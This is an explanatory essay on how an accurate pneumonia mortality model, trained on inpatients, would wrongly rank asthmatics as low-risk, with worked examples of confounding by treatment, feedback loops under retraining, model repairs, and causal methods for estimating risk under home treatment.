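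An earlier international review, *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* (Reyes, Hache-Marliere and colleagues, 2021), pooled seven studies of hospitalized patients and found an odds ratio of 0.87, which was not statistically significant. *In-hospital severe COVID-19 in a philanthropic tertiary hospital setting* (Rojas, Ost and colleagues, 2022), a study in São Paulo, found that 23 percent of asthmatics died compared with 38 percent of other patients, but it included only 52 asthmatics and the adjusted difference could have been due to chance.

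Doctors regard COPD, like asthma, as dangerous in someone with a lung infection. Reyes and colleagues found that COPD more than doubled the odds of death from COVID-19. A later study reported in Healio's *Asthma associated with lower mortality among patients hospitalized for COVID-19* (2023) also linked asthma with lower mortality and COPD with higher. In the Swiss pneumonia data, however, patients with COPD died slightly less often than their controls (5.8 percent compared with 6.7 percent). Extra caution by doctors therefore does not by itself predict which patients will do well. Outcomes also depend on how much damage the disease has done and how well it responds to treatment, and asthma generally responds better than COPD.

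### Which data would settle the question?

Of the three parts of the explanation, earlier arrival at hospital has the best support, though the evidence comes from influenza and the difference was modest. In the British study, the median delay was two days for both groups. It is plausible that hospitals admit asthmatics more readily, and this would produce the milder pneumonia that Terraneo and colleagues observed, but admitting milder cases could lower the death rate among inpatients without saving anyone. As for more intensive treatment, asthmatics with influenza clearly received more steroids, which probably helped those who were having an asthma attack. None of these studies shows that more asthmatics went to intensive care, the claim that Caruana and colleagues stated most firmly in 2015.

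Researchers would first check how many of the Pittsburgh asthmatics went to intensive care and how soon after their first symptoms they arrived. The original hospital charts would have shown who went to intensive care and perhaps when their symptoms began. The smaller PORT dataset included people treated at home, so researchers could have compared all the asthmatics in it with all the other patients, although it may have included too few deaths for a clear answer.

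Researchers could now test this much better with national health records, such as the Korean database, which covers outpatient visits, admissions, prescriptions and deaths. They could start with everyone diagnosed with pneumonia, at home or in hospital, and count deaths within 30 days. They could identify asthmatics from visits before the pneumonia began, so that the records would include asthma in patients who were too ill to mention it. If asthmatics died as often as other people of the same age and health, the lower death rate among inpatients would probably be a selection effect. If they still died less often, treatment, steroids and the biology of asthma would all remain possible explanations.

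Testing whether aggressive care explains the lower death rate would require comparing similar patients who received different care. Caruana and colleagues noted that it is usually unethical to assign care at random, and few doctors would agree to withhold intensive care from asthmatics who seemed to need it. But hospitals differ in how readily they use intensive care. If aggressive treatment protects asthmatics, those who live near hospitals that use it freely should survive pneumonia more often than similar asthmatics elsewhere, and this difference should be larger than the same difference among patients without asthma.

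## How can a correct prediction lead to a wrong decision?

A model can correctly predict that few asthmatics with pneumonia will die, and a hospital can still cause deaths by using that prediction to send them home. The low death rate was measured in patients whom hospitals treated in a certain way, and the admission decision changes that treatment. The evidence that good care explains the asthmatics' survival is mixed, but an invented example in which care is the whole explanation shows the problem most clearly.

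### Two kinds of risk

Suppose 10,000 people catch pneumonia, 1,000 of whom have asthma. Their chance of dying depends on where doctors treat them.

| | Risk of death in hospital | Risk of death at home | Lives saved by admitting 1,000 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthmatics | 5% | 25% | 200 |
| Others | 11% | 13% | 20 |

So far, hospitals have admitted every pneumonia patient. A model trained on their records correctly predicts that 5 percent of asthmatics and 11 percent of other patients will die. It therefore ranks asthmatics as the patients at lowest risk, although they benefit ten times as much from admission as the others do.

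The model estimates the risk under past care, which is the chance that a patient of a given kind dies when treated as such patients were in the training data. The hospital needs the risk under a chosen treatment, which is the chance of death if all such patients received that treatment, such as home care. Let $x$ be a patient's recorded characteristics, and let $Y$ be 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. Let $Y_1$ be the outcome the patient would have in hospital and $Y_0$ the outcome at home. The risk under past care is $P(Y=1 \mid x)$, and the risks under the two treatments are $P(Y_1=1 \mid x)$ and $P(Y_0=1 \mid x)$.

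Risk under past care is an average of the risks under each treatment, weighted by how often doctors chose it:

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = \pi_0(x)\,P(Y_1=1 \mid x) + \big(1-\pi_0(x)\big)\,P(Y_0=1 \mid x)$$

The past treatment policy, $\pi_0(x)$, is the share of patients like $x$ whom doctors admitted. The asthmatics' risk under past care is 5 percent if doctors admitted all of them, 15 percent if they admitted half, and 25 percent if they admitted none. The policy even affects whether a model learns that asthma lowers or raises the risk. If doctors admitted all the other patients but fewer than 70 percent of the asthmatics, a model trained on everyone would learn that asthma raises it.

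The formula holds only if "hospital" and "home" mean the same thing in it as in the records, and if treating one patient doesn't affect another, for example by taking the last bed. Doctors must also not have based their choices on unrecorded factors that affect survival. Suppose they admitted the sicker half of the asthmatics and sent the milder half home, but the records do not show who was sicker. The sicker half would die at 8 percent in hospital and 45 percent at home, and the milder half at 2 percent and 5 percent. The average risks are still 5 percent in hospital and 25 percent at home, so the formula gives a risk under past care of 15 percent, but the actual death rate would be 6.5 percent. Admission would also look harmful, because the records would show 8 percent dying in hospital and 5 percent at home.

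*The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke based on more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure drugs, the predicted five-year risk is 11 percent. If the user changes only the entry for the drugs to "no", the prediction falls to 8 percent. This does not mean she should stop taking them. Doctors probably prescribed the drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, which is not one of the model's inputs.

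"In hospital" can also cover different treatments. The 5 percent in the example could come from 80 percent of asthmatics going to intensive care, where 3 percent die, and 20 percent going to an ordinary ward, where 13 percent die. A doctor who used the 5 percent figure to justify a ward bed would be making the same mistake as one who used it to send the patient home.

### Following the model

Suppose the hospitals now send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8 percent. That means all of the asthmatics and nobody else.

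| Policy | Deaths among asthmatics | Deaths among others | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 50 | 990 | 1,040 |
| Follow the model and send the 1,000 asthmatics home | 250 | 990 | 1,240 |
| Send 1,000 of the others home instead | 50 | 1,010 | 1,060 |

Following the model frees 1,000 beds by sending home patients with asthma, but it causes 200 deaths. Sending home 1,000 patients without asthma would free as many beds and cause 20 deaths.

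To choose well, the hospitals need to know how much admission lowers each patient's risk, $P(Y_0=1 \mid x) - P(Y_1=1 \mid x)$. The reduction is 20 percentage points for asthmatics and 2 for the others. But according to *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026), the most common kind of automated decision system only predicts the outcome, without estimating how the decision would change it.

Ranking people by risk often works reasonably well anyway. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that giving help to the people at highest risk tended to do more good than giving it out at random. Giving it to those who would benefit most did even more good, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people whatever the benefit. But real datasets can be too small to show reliably who benefits.

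Ranking patients by risk works badly for those with asthma because treatment has already lowered their recorded risk. The better a treatment works for a group that routinely gets it, the less that group appears to need it.

Critics have used the asthma case to argue for different prediction targets. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (2017) argues that doctors deciding how aggressively to treat someone want to know how that person would fare without treatment. In the example, this is the risk at home, which is correctly higher for asthmatics than for other patients. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) proposes the risk of death if every patient received the same quality of care. This would also remove the asthmatics' advantage. If everyone in the example went to an ordinary ward, 13 percent of asthmatics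 would die, compared with 11 percent of other patients, assuming those others were already treated there. But this target only measures risk in hospital, and the admission decision also requires the risk at home.

### The home-treatment assumption

The Pittsburgh researchers knew about this gap. In 1995, Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that a model trained on inpatients had learned to predict a low or higher risk of inpatient death, and they named its two classes accordingly. They listed as a limitation their assumption that patients with a very low death rate in hospital would not have a higher one as outpatients, which they planned to check with the PORT data.

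In 1997, Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption, set apart from the rest of the text, that a hospital patient with a very low probability of death "would also have a very low probability of death if treated at home". They said they needed this for pragmatic reasons, because their database had no outpatients. Elsewhere in the paper, they also distinguished prediction from intervention. They noted that the data could not be used to distinguish between some of their belief networks, but that this made no difference for predicting deaths, as opposed to predicting the effects of treatments.

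The 2005 paper had the PORT data, but it still assumed, without testing, that every patient the model recommended for home treatment would have had the same outcome at home as they actually had, including those whom doctors had admitted. This assumption was stronger than the earlier version because it applied to each patient individually. A footnote acknowledged that nobody knew how the 132 hospitalized patients in this group would have done at home.

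Cooper and colleagues did cite some experimental support for the assumption. In a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, giving clinicians the output of a model that predicted deaths reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. This is good evidence that the assumption can work on average. It is weaker evidence for asthmatics, because an average can hide harm to a small group, particularly if the model didn't treat that group as low-risk.

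Asthma would violate all three versions if asthmatics who are safe in hospital would be in much more danger at home. The 1997 version covers only patients at very low risk, so it excludes the average asthmatic in the example, whose risk is 5 percent. The problem arises for asthmatics who are young or only mildly ill. The 2015 model's asthma term lowers the odds of death by 20 percent, which would take a patient from a 1.2 percent risk to just under 1 percent. If doctors sent home everyone below 1 percent, they would wrongly send this patient home because of the asthma term.

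Van Geloven and colleagues write that the assumption "was false", citing asthma. Inpatient records can't establish this because they don't include death rates for patients treated at home. The assumption is medically implausible for asthmatics, but the project's main papers never tested it for them.

A model can rely on the same assumption without anyone stating it. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Its developers did not account for some people in the data starting statins during the ten years of follow-up. A patient may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later took the drug that the doctor is now thinking of withholding.

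### Why a test set cannot reveal the error

In the example, hospitals admitted everyone in both the training data and the test set. The model predicts that 5 percent of the asthmatics in the test set will die, and 5 percent do. Records from another hospital with the same treatment policy would give the same result.

The more dangerous model can even score higher on the test. The AUCs below compare two very simple models, one that ranks all asthmatics as lower risk than everyone else and one that ranks them as higher risk. Ties between patients count as half a correct ranking.

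| Model | AUC on inpatients | AUC if everyone stayed at home |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks asthmatics safest | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Ranks asthmatics at highest risk | 0.47 | 0.54 |

A researcher who picked the model with the higher AUC on inpatients would pick the one that sends asthmatics home. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) analyses the general problem. It shows that AUC can be biased when the test data include people who received an intervention, and derives the exact condition under which this bias leads researchers to choose the wrong model.

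When doctors have admitted everyone, $\pi_0(x)$ is 1, so the formula multiplies the risk at home by zero. The records are then consistent with any home death rate from 0 to 100 percent. A million more inpatient records would make the 5 percent estimate more precise but would not narrow that range.

*Prediction under interventions* (2023) explains that once a patient has received one treatment, nobody can observe what would have happened under another. Researchers can sometimes use similar patients who received the other treatment as a substitute, but a database of inpatients includes nobody who was treated at home. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but that such a trial would be unethical because it would send some severely ill patients home.

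Researchers still often use data on treated patients to guide decisions about whether to treat. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted how patients would fare on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

The same missing outcomes make it hard to estimate what a new policy would achieve. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) points out that researchers can use a test set to measure the accuracy of predictions, but not to directly measure the value of a policy. Of 55 papers that reported improvements from such policies, 53 used a model to fill in unobserved outcomes. If researchers use the same model to choose and evaluate a policy, the model's errors tend to make the policy look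 better than it is. The 2005 Pittsburgh estimate of savings was based on a simpler substitute for the missing outcomes, the home-treatment assumption.

### When the prediction is useful

An insurer could use the asthma prediction without any of these problems. Caruana pointed out in 2017 that a model that takes asthma into account would help an insurer better decide what to charge and how much to set aside for the care of patients who survive. In his example, an insurer that applied the overall death rate of 10.4 percent to 1,000 asthmatics would expect 896 survivors, when the correct number is 950.

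The insurer wants to know what will happen if hospitals carry on as before, so risk under past care is the right thing to predict. The prediction stays correct as long as nobody uses it to change the patients' care. If the insurer began refusing to pay for hospital treatment of "low-risk" patients, it would in effect be deciding whom to admit, and many more asthmatics would die than it had predicted.

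Caruana concluded that whether a model is correct depends on what people use it for. He also attributed the problem to the data, not the machine learning. In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) reject that kind of explanation. They argue that the model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with usual inpatient care, while its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. This seems a better description than blaming the data, because even perfectly accurate records that the insurer could rely on would still lack the death rates at home.

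### Not a fluke or a recording error

Models can also go wrong by learning patterns that are not real. A model may pick up a coincidence in its training data, and will then usually do worse on a test set. It may also learn from an accident of how researchers assembled the data. Lasko and colleagues give the example of a team that collects mostly sick patients from one source and mostly healthy ones from another, then numbers them in order. The model can learn that a low patient number means disease, which is useless for new patients.

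The asthma pattern is different if the doctors' explanation is right, because it would last as long as doctors kept treating asthmatics the same way. In that case, asthma leads to prompt and intensive care, which prevents deaths. In a model with no information about the care, its benefit appears as an effect of asthma. In the example, asthma nearly doubles the risk of death when everyone stays at home, and hospital care more than cancels out this increase.

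If asthmatics instead survived more often because hospitals admitted them with milder pneumonia, hospital care would not be the reason for their survival, and sending them home might do little harm. How dangerous the model would have been therefore depends on whether the doctors' explanation is right. Under either explanation, the inpatient records lack information about home treatment, so they can't show whether sending asthmatics home would be safe.

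A model can also mislead by adjusting for a step on the causal path, meaning something that the risk factor itself causes. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a study of more than 17 million British adults in which current smokers seemed less likely to die of COVID-19 after adjustment for other factors, including lung diseases that smoking can cause. Adjusting for those diseases probably removed part of smoking's harm from the estimate. The researchers warned against reading the result as cause and effect, but some policymakers did, and France nearly left smokers out of its measures to protect vulnerable people.

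### When does following a model cause harm?

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out exact conditions for a simple case. They consider one treatment and patients who differ in one yes-or-no feature. Doctors previously treated everyone or no one, but now treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a cut-off, so patients with the feature get different care from those without it. The mix of patients stays the same.

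Under these assumptions, a model harms a group in exactly two situations:

- Doctors used to give the group a treatment that helped, and the model leads them to withhold it.
- Doctors used to withhold a treatment that would hurt the group, and the model leads them to give it.

These conditions do not include the model's accuracy on past data. In the invented example, the model's predictions are correct, but using them to decide care harms asthmatics by removing a treatment that had cut their risk from 25 to 5 percent.

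Van Amsterdam and colleagues were most concerned about harm that monitoring would miss. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a poor outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy, although such tumours respond to it best. These patients die sooner as a result, so the model seems to predict survival better. In simulations, the AUC of a harmful model could rise by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

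*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar case with ECMO. If doctors withhold ECMO from anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10 percent, and this excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, those patients' survival may get worse because they no longer receive it. Nobody will then notice if the technology improves enough to help them.

The asthma model predicts that asthmatics will live, but acting on that prediction makes more of them die, so the prediction is not self-fulfilling. In the example, the model's AUC across all patients drops from 0.53 to 0.44. The drop alone doesn't show whether using the model harms or helps patients. According to the conditions that van Amsterdam and colleagues derived, it means harm if doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only high-risk patients. But the AUC also drops if doctors used to treat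 no one and now give high-risk patients an effective treatment, because the treatment saves people the model predicted would die.

The hospital would notice the drop only if it followed up the patients it sent home. Among its remaining inpatients, 11 percent would die, as the model predicted. The MedisGroups data counted only deaths in the admitting hospital, so a hospital that kept similar records could miss all the extra deaths.

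Calibration would be a better warning sign. A model is calibrated if, for example, 5 percent of the patients with a predicted risk of 5 percent die. Once the hospital sends asthmatics home, 25 percent of this group die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated only if doctors don't change treatment, or change it only for patients to whom it makes no difference. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions.

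This conclusion is too strong for the admission decision. The Pittsburgh team was looking for patients who would do as well at home as in the hospital, at a fraction of the cost. A model that found them would stay calibrated and be very useful. The 2005 version of the home-treatment assumption implies that sending the recommended patients home would leave their outcomes unchanged.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues assume in their proofs that doctors treat either everyone or no one, and they leave mixed policies to future work. Doctors rarely treat patients this way, but the assumption does suit a database of inpatients, all of whom were admitted.

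### What happens when the model is retrained

In the example, retraining the model on new outcomes does not permanently correct the error. If the new data include patients at home, 25 percent of asthmatics die, compared with 11 percent of the others, and the asthma weight in a logistic regression switches from −0.85 to +0.99. The hospitals then admit asthmatics again, their death rate returns to 5 percent, and the next model again ranks them safest. Total deaths alternate between 1,240 and 1,040, even though each model correctly summarizes its training data.

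Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that repeatedly retraining a model can make its predictions cycle between two values. They assume that doctors intervene more when the predicted risk is higher, and that intervening lowers the risk. The cycle occurs if the response is strong enough, while a weaker response can let the predictions settle on a single value.

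A variation on the example shows how they settle. Suppose doctors respond gradually, and the share of asthmatics they admit is four times the predicted risk. A prediction of 5 percent leads them to admit 20 percent of asthmatics, and a prediction of 25 percent leads them to admit all of them. If $r$ is the current prediction, the death rate in the next round is

$$0.25 - 0.20 \times 4r = 0.25 - 0.8r$$

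The predictions start at 5 percent, move to 21 percent, 8.2 percent and 18.4 percent, and eventually settle at 13.9 percent. Doctors then admit 56 percent of the 1,000 asthmatics, and 13.9 percent of the 1,000 die, as predicted. The model is now accurate and stable, but 139 asthmatics die instead of 50. Liley and colleagues describe such a model as predicting its own effect, and argue that neither this nor the endless switching is desirable.

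They also compare the problem to flu vaccination. A risk assessment leads to widespread vaccination, which makes flu rarer. A new assessment based on the later data could then suggest that people no longer need the vaccine. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) makes the same point about medical models in general. If a model is fitted to data collected after doctors began using an earlier model, it estimates only the risk that remains while they keep using the earlier one. People may also lose trust in a model that works. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that when a predicted outcome does not happen, the public may conclude that the prediction was wrong.

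Retraining the model only on inpatients would not make it predict a higher risk for asthmatics. If every asthmatic stayed at home, the new data would include no asthmatics. If doctors ignored the model and still admitted a few typical asthmatics, about 5 percent of them would die, and the new model would again predict a lower risk for patients with asthma.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studied a broader class of these feedback loops, in which each outcome is a stable part plus a multiple of the current prediction. The multiple is positive when predictions are self-fulfilling, as when a video site promotes whatever it expects people to watch, and negative when they are self-defeating, as when a traffic forecast sends every driver down the same road. Ordinary retraining settles only if the multiple is between −1 and 1. In the asthma example, the multiple is −0.8 and the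 stable part is 25 percent, the risk at home.

Hardt also shows that three successive predictions are enough to recover both numbers. The asthmatics' predicted risk rose 16 points, from 5 to 21 percent, and then fell 12.8 points, to 8.2 percent. Dividing −12.8 by 16 gives the multiple, −0.8, and adding 0.8 × 5 to 21 gives the risk at home, 25 percent. But the hospitals would know that risk only because they had sent most of the asthmatics home in the first round and some had died there.

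## Which repairs were available, and what does each achieve?

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues listed several ways to repair the Pittsburgh models. The team could have removed the asthma feature from the neural network's data, retrained the network without asthmatics, or changed the recorded outcome of every asthmatic to death. In the interpretable models, the team could have deleted the asthma rule or changed the asthma weight to zero or a positive number. These repairs mostly make a model less likely to send asthmatics home. But doctors can't learn from any of them how dangerous home treatment would be for an asthmatic, because that takes data on similar patients treated at home and in hospital.

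### Removing the feature

In the same invented example, 10,000 pneumonia patients are all treated in hospital, where 5 percent of the 1,000 asthmatics and 11 percent of the 9,000 others die. At home, 25 percent of the asthmatics and 13 percent of the others would die. The hospitals plan to send home everyone whose predicted risk of death is below 8 percent.

If asthma was the model's only feature, deleting it gives every patient the average risk of 10.4 percent. The asthmatics then stay in hospital, which is the right result, but 10.4 percent is still less than half the risk they would face at home.

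That gap matters for patients close to a cut-off. In the example, asthma multiplies the odds of dying at home by about 2.2. If the same ratio holds for a young patient whose risk at home would be 0.8 percent without asthma, the risk with asthma is about 1.8 percent. A model without information about asthma predicts the same low risk in both cases, so a 1 percent cut-off would send the patient home with or without asthma.

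Deleting the asthma feature can also fail because other features carry the same information. Suppose that 60 percent of asthmatics wheeze and 50 percent take steroids, compared with 10 percent and 2 percent of other patients. Suppose also that each feature predicts death only as a sign of asthma, and that wheezing and steroid use are unrelated within each group. A model trained on wheezing and steroid use, but not asthma, would learn the following.

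| Recorded findings | Asthmatics | Others | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheezing and steroids | 300 | 18 | 5.3% |
| Steroids only | 200 | 162 | 7.7% |
| Wheezing only | 300 | 882 | 9.5% |
| Neither | 200 | 7,938 | 10.9% |

The hospitals would send home everyone who takes steroids, including 500 asthmatics. About 100 more of those asthmatics would die than if they had stayed in the hospital. Nobody could find the cause by looking for an asthma term, because the model no longer has one.

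The real data had several features related to asthma. The MedisGroups records included wheezing, chronic lung disease and the number of other diseases. The later PORT data, as Cooper and colleagues listed them, also included steroid use in the past 90 days and an intensive-care admission for asthma in the past year. Caruana wrote in 2017 that removing the variables for asthma, chest pain and heart disease could not solve the problem.

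### Removing or relabelling the patients

Retraining without asthmatics deals with the features correlated with asthma, such as wheezing and steroid use. In the example, the model learns only from the other 9,000 patients, among whom these features make no difference to risk, so it predicts 11 percent for everybody. The repair works only as well as the charts identify asthmatics, because patients with unrecorded asthma stay in the training data and can still make wheezing look safe.

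If asthmatics are removed only from the training data, the model gives an asthmatic the predicted risk of a similar hospital patient without asthma. That prediction would be right only if asthma made no difference and home were as safe as hospital. A more careful repair would also exclude asthmatics from the model's use and leave their admission decisions to doctors. The Pittsburgh team had already excluded patients with AIDS and could have done the same for those with asthma.

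Relabelling asthmatics as deaths is a much more drastic repair. Caruana and colleagues described it as a way to reflect the care these patients had received, but noted that it unfortunately confounds care with death. In the example, it raises the recorded death rate from 10.4 to 19.9 percent. A logistic regression with an asthma feature then has no finite best weight for that feature, because every increase fits the false labels slightly better. The software stops at some large weight, and the model gives asthmatics a risk close to 100 percent.

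A model trained on the false labels without an asthma feature would also overestimate the risk for patients who wheeze but don't have asthma. Among the 1,500 patients who wheeze, the labels would record all 600 asthmatics and 99 of the others as deaths, so the model would predict a 47 percent risk of death for anyone who wheezes. The relabelling only gets asthmatics admitted, which a hospital could do with one written instruction to admit every asthmatic, without corrupting the data for everyone else.

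### Deleting the rule

Deleting a rule from a list is easy, but its effect depends on the rules that remain. The 2005 version of the rule learner turned rules into a probability by adding up the strengths of all the rules that matched a patient and taking the share that predicted a bad outcome. Suppose an asthmatic matches the asthma rule, with a strength of 0.95, another rule predicting survival, with 0.92, and one rule predicting death, with 0.65. The predicted risk is

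$$\frac{0.65}{0.95 + 0.92 + 0.65} \approx 26\%$$

Without the asthma rule, the figure is 0.65/1.57, or about 41 percent. The change would be much smaller for an asthmatic who matched several more survival rules. In the 1995 system, deleting the rule errs toward caution, because an asthmatic who matched no other rule would go into the high-risk group by default.

The rule learner might have rejected a rule such as "if the patient wheezes and is under 60, predict survival" because the asthma rule already covered the same patients. If the team had banned the asthma rule and run the program again, that rule could have taken its place. Deleting the asthma rule from the finished list would have avoided this, though any similar rules already on the list would have remained.

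### Editing a weight or a curve

Changing a weight in a logistic regression, or redrawing a term in an additive model such as the GA2M, gives more control. Both models add up log-odds, so the edit shifts an asthmatic's total score by a known amount. The table shows how three asthma terms change a baseline risk of 10 percent.

| Asthma term | Predicted risk for an otherwise average asthmatic |
|---|---|
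| −0.3 (asthma lowers risk) | 7.6% |
| 0 (term removed) | 10.0% |
| +0.5 (asthma raises risk) | 15.5% |

Setting a term to zero after training is better than deleting the feature beforehand. When asthma is in the model during training, its own term can absorb the pattern. In the example, wheezing and steroids then get no weight, so zeroing the asthma weight in a logistic regression gives every asthmatic a predicted risk of 11 percent, however many of these signs they have. Caruana therefore advised in later slides keeping potentially offending features in the model, letting it become "as biased as it can be", and editing the terms afterwards.

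The separation is never this clean in real data. If charts leave out some patients' asthma, the wheezing term will still reflect part of the link between asthma and lower risk. The count of other diseases probably included asthma too, so an editor would have to correct both terms. Retraining can also undo the corrections, because the other curves may shift.

### Where would the expert's number come from?

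Setting the asthma term to zero is a natural choice for an editor who distrusts it, but this assumes that asthma makes no difference to risk. A positive value fits medical opinion better because doctors know that asthma is dangerous, though that knowledge doesn't establish how large the value should be.

In the example, an asthma term of about +0.99, applied to the other patients' 11 percent risk, would produce the correct home risk of 25 percent. A term of +0.5 would produce only 17 percent. An expert could choose between these numbers only by knowing how many asthmatics die at home, which the inpatient data leave out. Even with the right number, the model would mix two kinds of risk, predicting the asthmatics' risk at home and everyone else's risk in hospital.

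Clinical trials can sometimes supply the treatment effects needed to adjust a risk model. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, discuss a study that adjusted its model using treatment effects from outside sources such as trials, because some patients in its data had started treatment after the moment of prediction. They call this approach pragmatic and promising. For asthma, the equivalent would be a trial comparing hospital with home treatment for asthmatics who have pneumonia, but it would be hard to run one that included the sicker patients.

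An editor could instead present the number as a safety margin. If doctors send home patients with a predicted risk below 1 percent, adding 0.5 for asthma means that an asthmatic goes home only if the predicted risk before that addition is below about 0.6 percent. Doctors can debate whether that is cautious enough without claiming that anyone has measured the effect.

Another weakness of editing is that people edit only what looks wrong. Caruana and colleagues planned to investigate chronic lung disease and chest pain because the model's terms for them also had a surprising sign. But treatment can hide most of a danger without reversing the term's sign. Suppose another condition raises the risk at home from 13 to 40 percent, and good hospital care holds it to 12 percent. A model trained on inpatients would learn that the condition raises the risk slightly, from 11 to 12 percent. A doctor reading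 the model would find this reasonable and leave it alone, though the error is larger than the one for asthma.

### Counting rescues as bad outcomes

The 2005 study dealt with part of the problem by predicting dire outcomes instead of deaths alone. Of the 79 test patients who had a dire outcome, 45 survived, and 27 of those qualified only because they went to intensive care.

The broader outcome helps only with patients who become very ill before treatment saves them. In the example, hospital care saves 200 of the 1,000 asthmatics. Suppose 80 of those 200 go into respiratory failure and recover in intensive care, while prompt treatment keeps the other 120 from getting that ill. The asthmatics' recorded risk is then 5 percent for death and 13 percent for a dire outcome. At home, their risk of death is 25 percent, and their risk of a dire outcome would be higher.

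Cooper and colleagues counted intensive-care admissions only when they were for specified emergencies. This seems wise, since doctors may have sent some asthmatics to intensive care as a precaution. Counting every admission would have made asthmatics look riskier, but part of that increase would have reflected doctors' worry about them.

van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, call it a "composite" strategy when researchers count a treatment as part of the bad outcome. It can make sense when the treatment very probably prevented an imminent event. But the predictions hold only while doctors keep giving the treatment to the same kinds of patient, so they cannot guide the decision to start it. The 2005 outcome has the same limitation for admission. It records what happened under the doctors' existing treatment policy, only in more detail than a count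 of deaths.

### Stating which risk the model should predict

The alternative is to estimate the risk under a chosen treatment directly. Van Geloven's team showed how much the choice of risk matters with data on 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, they estimated these ten-year risks:

| Question | Risk |
|---|---|
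| Death, with transplants given out as in the past | 43% |
| Death, if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% |
| Death before receiving a transplant | 34% |
| Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% |

All four are answers to "what is this patient's risk?", but the team argued that only the second can help decide whether to give the treatment. Their model used just age and type of dialysis, so the numbers are only an illustration.

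For pneumonia, the researchers would have to define the two treatments, hospital admission and home treatment, before looking at any data. Slides for a seminar by van Geloven, hosted by ViCBiostat, give the example of the 30-day risk of death if a pneumonia patient with certain characteristics is admitted to hospital. Deciding whether to admit the patient also requires the 30-day risk of death under home treatment.

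*Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) recommends doing this by writing the protocol of a "target trial", the randomized trial the researchers would run if they could. The protocol states who is eligible, what the treatments are, how patients are assigned to them, what the outcome is, and when follow-up starts and ends.

A target trial for the admission decision might include adults whom an emergency doctor has just diagnosed with pneumonia. One group would enter hospital that day. The other would be treated at home, taking antibiotics and coming to hospital if they got worse. The researchers would count every death within 30 days, wherever it happened. The MedisGroups data don't meet this protocol because they contain no home group, omit deaths after discharge, and mix findings from before the decision with those from the next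 48 hours.

### Estimating the risk at home

Without a real trial, researchers have to use the choices that doctors actually made. Van Geloven's team named three conditions for this:

- *Exchangeability* means that the data include enough of the factors that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patient's survival. If doctors admitted people who looked exhausted, the data must show who looked exhausted.
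- *Consistency* means that the treatment in the data is the one in the question. A patient sent home with a nurse's daily visits does not show what happens to someone sent home alone.
- *Positivity*, or overlap, means that every kind of patient in the data had some chance of receiving each treatment.

The earlier example of sicker and milder asthmatics shows how the adjustment works. Suppose there are 1,000 of each. As before, the sicker patients have an 8 percent risk of death in hospital and a 45 percent risk at home, while the milder ones have a 2 percent risk in hospital and a 5 percent risk at home. This time, doctors admit 90 percent of the sicker patients and 30 percent of the milder ones.

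| | Admitted | Deaths | Sent home | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 900 | 72 | 100 | 45 |
| Milder | 300 | 6 | 700 | 35 |
| Total | 1,200 | 78 | 800 | 80 |

A model trained only on the patients who went home would predict a risk of 80/800, or 10 percent, which is far too low because doctors sent home mostly the milder cases. Van Geloven and colleagues warned in 2024 that restricting the data this way does not solve the problem, because the untreated patients usually differ from the patients a doctor still has to decide about.

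Inverse probability weighting corrects the mix. Only one in ten of the sicker patients went home, so each of them counts as ten people. Seven in ten of the milder patients went home, so each counts as 1/0.7, or about 1.43:

$$\frac{45 \times 10 + 35 \times \frac{1}{0.7}}{2{,}000} = \frac{450 + 50}{2{,}000} = 25\%$$

The same calculation for the admitted patients gives 5 percent. In a second method, the g-formula, researchers model the risk of death from severity and place of treatment, use the model to predict what would happen if everyone went home, and average the predictions. Here the average of 45 and 5 percent is 25 percent, the same result as the first method's. With dozens of variables, the two methods rely on different models and can disagree, which is a useful warning.

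The researchers need an unbiased estimate of how admission affects patients with asthma. Asthma only identifies the group, so neither method requires it to have a causal effect.

In *Predicting counterfactual risks under hypothetical treatment strategies*, Dickerman, Dahabreh and colleagues (2022) built a conventional model of the five-year risk of death for people receiving HIV care from the US Veterans Health Administration, then used the g-formula to predict that risk under different hypothetical treatment strategies. This approach suits the pneumonia problem well, because once a hospital starts using a decision aid, its treatment policy differs from the one in the training data.

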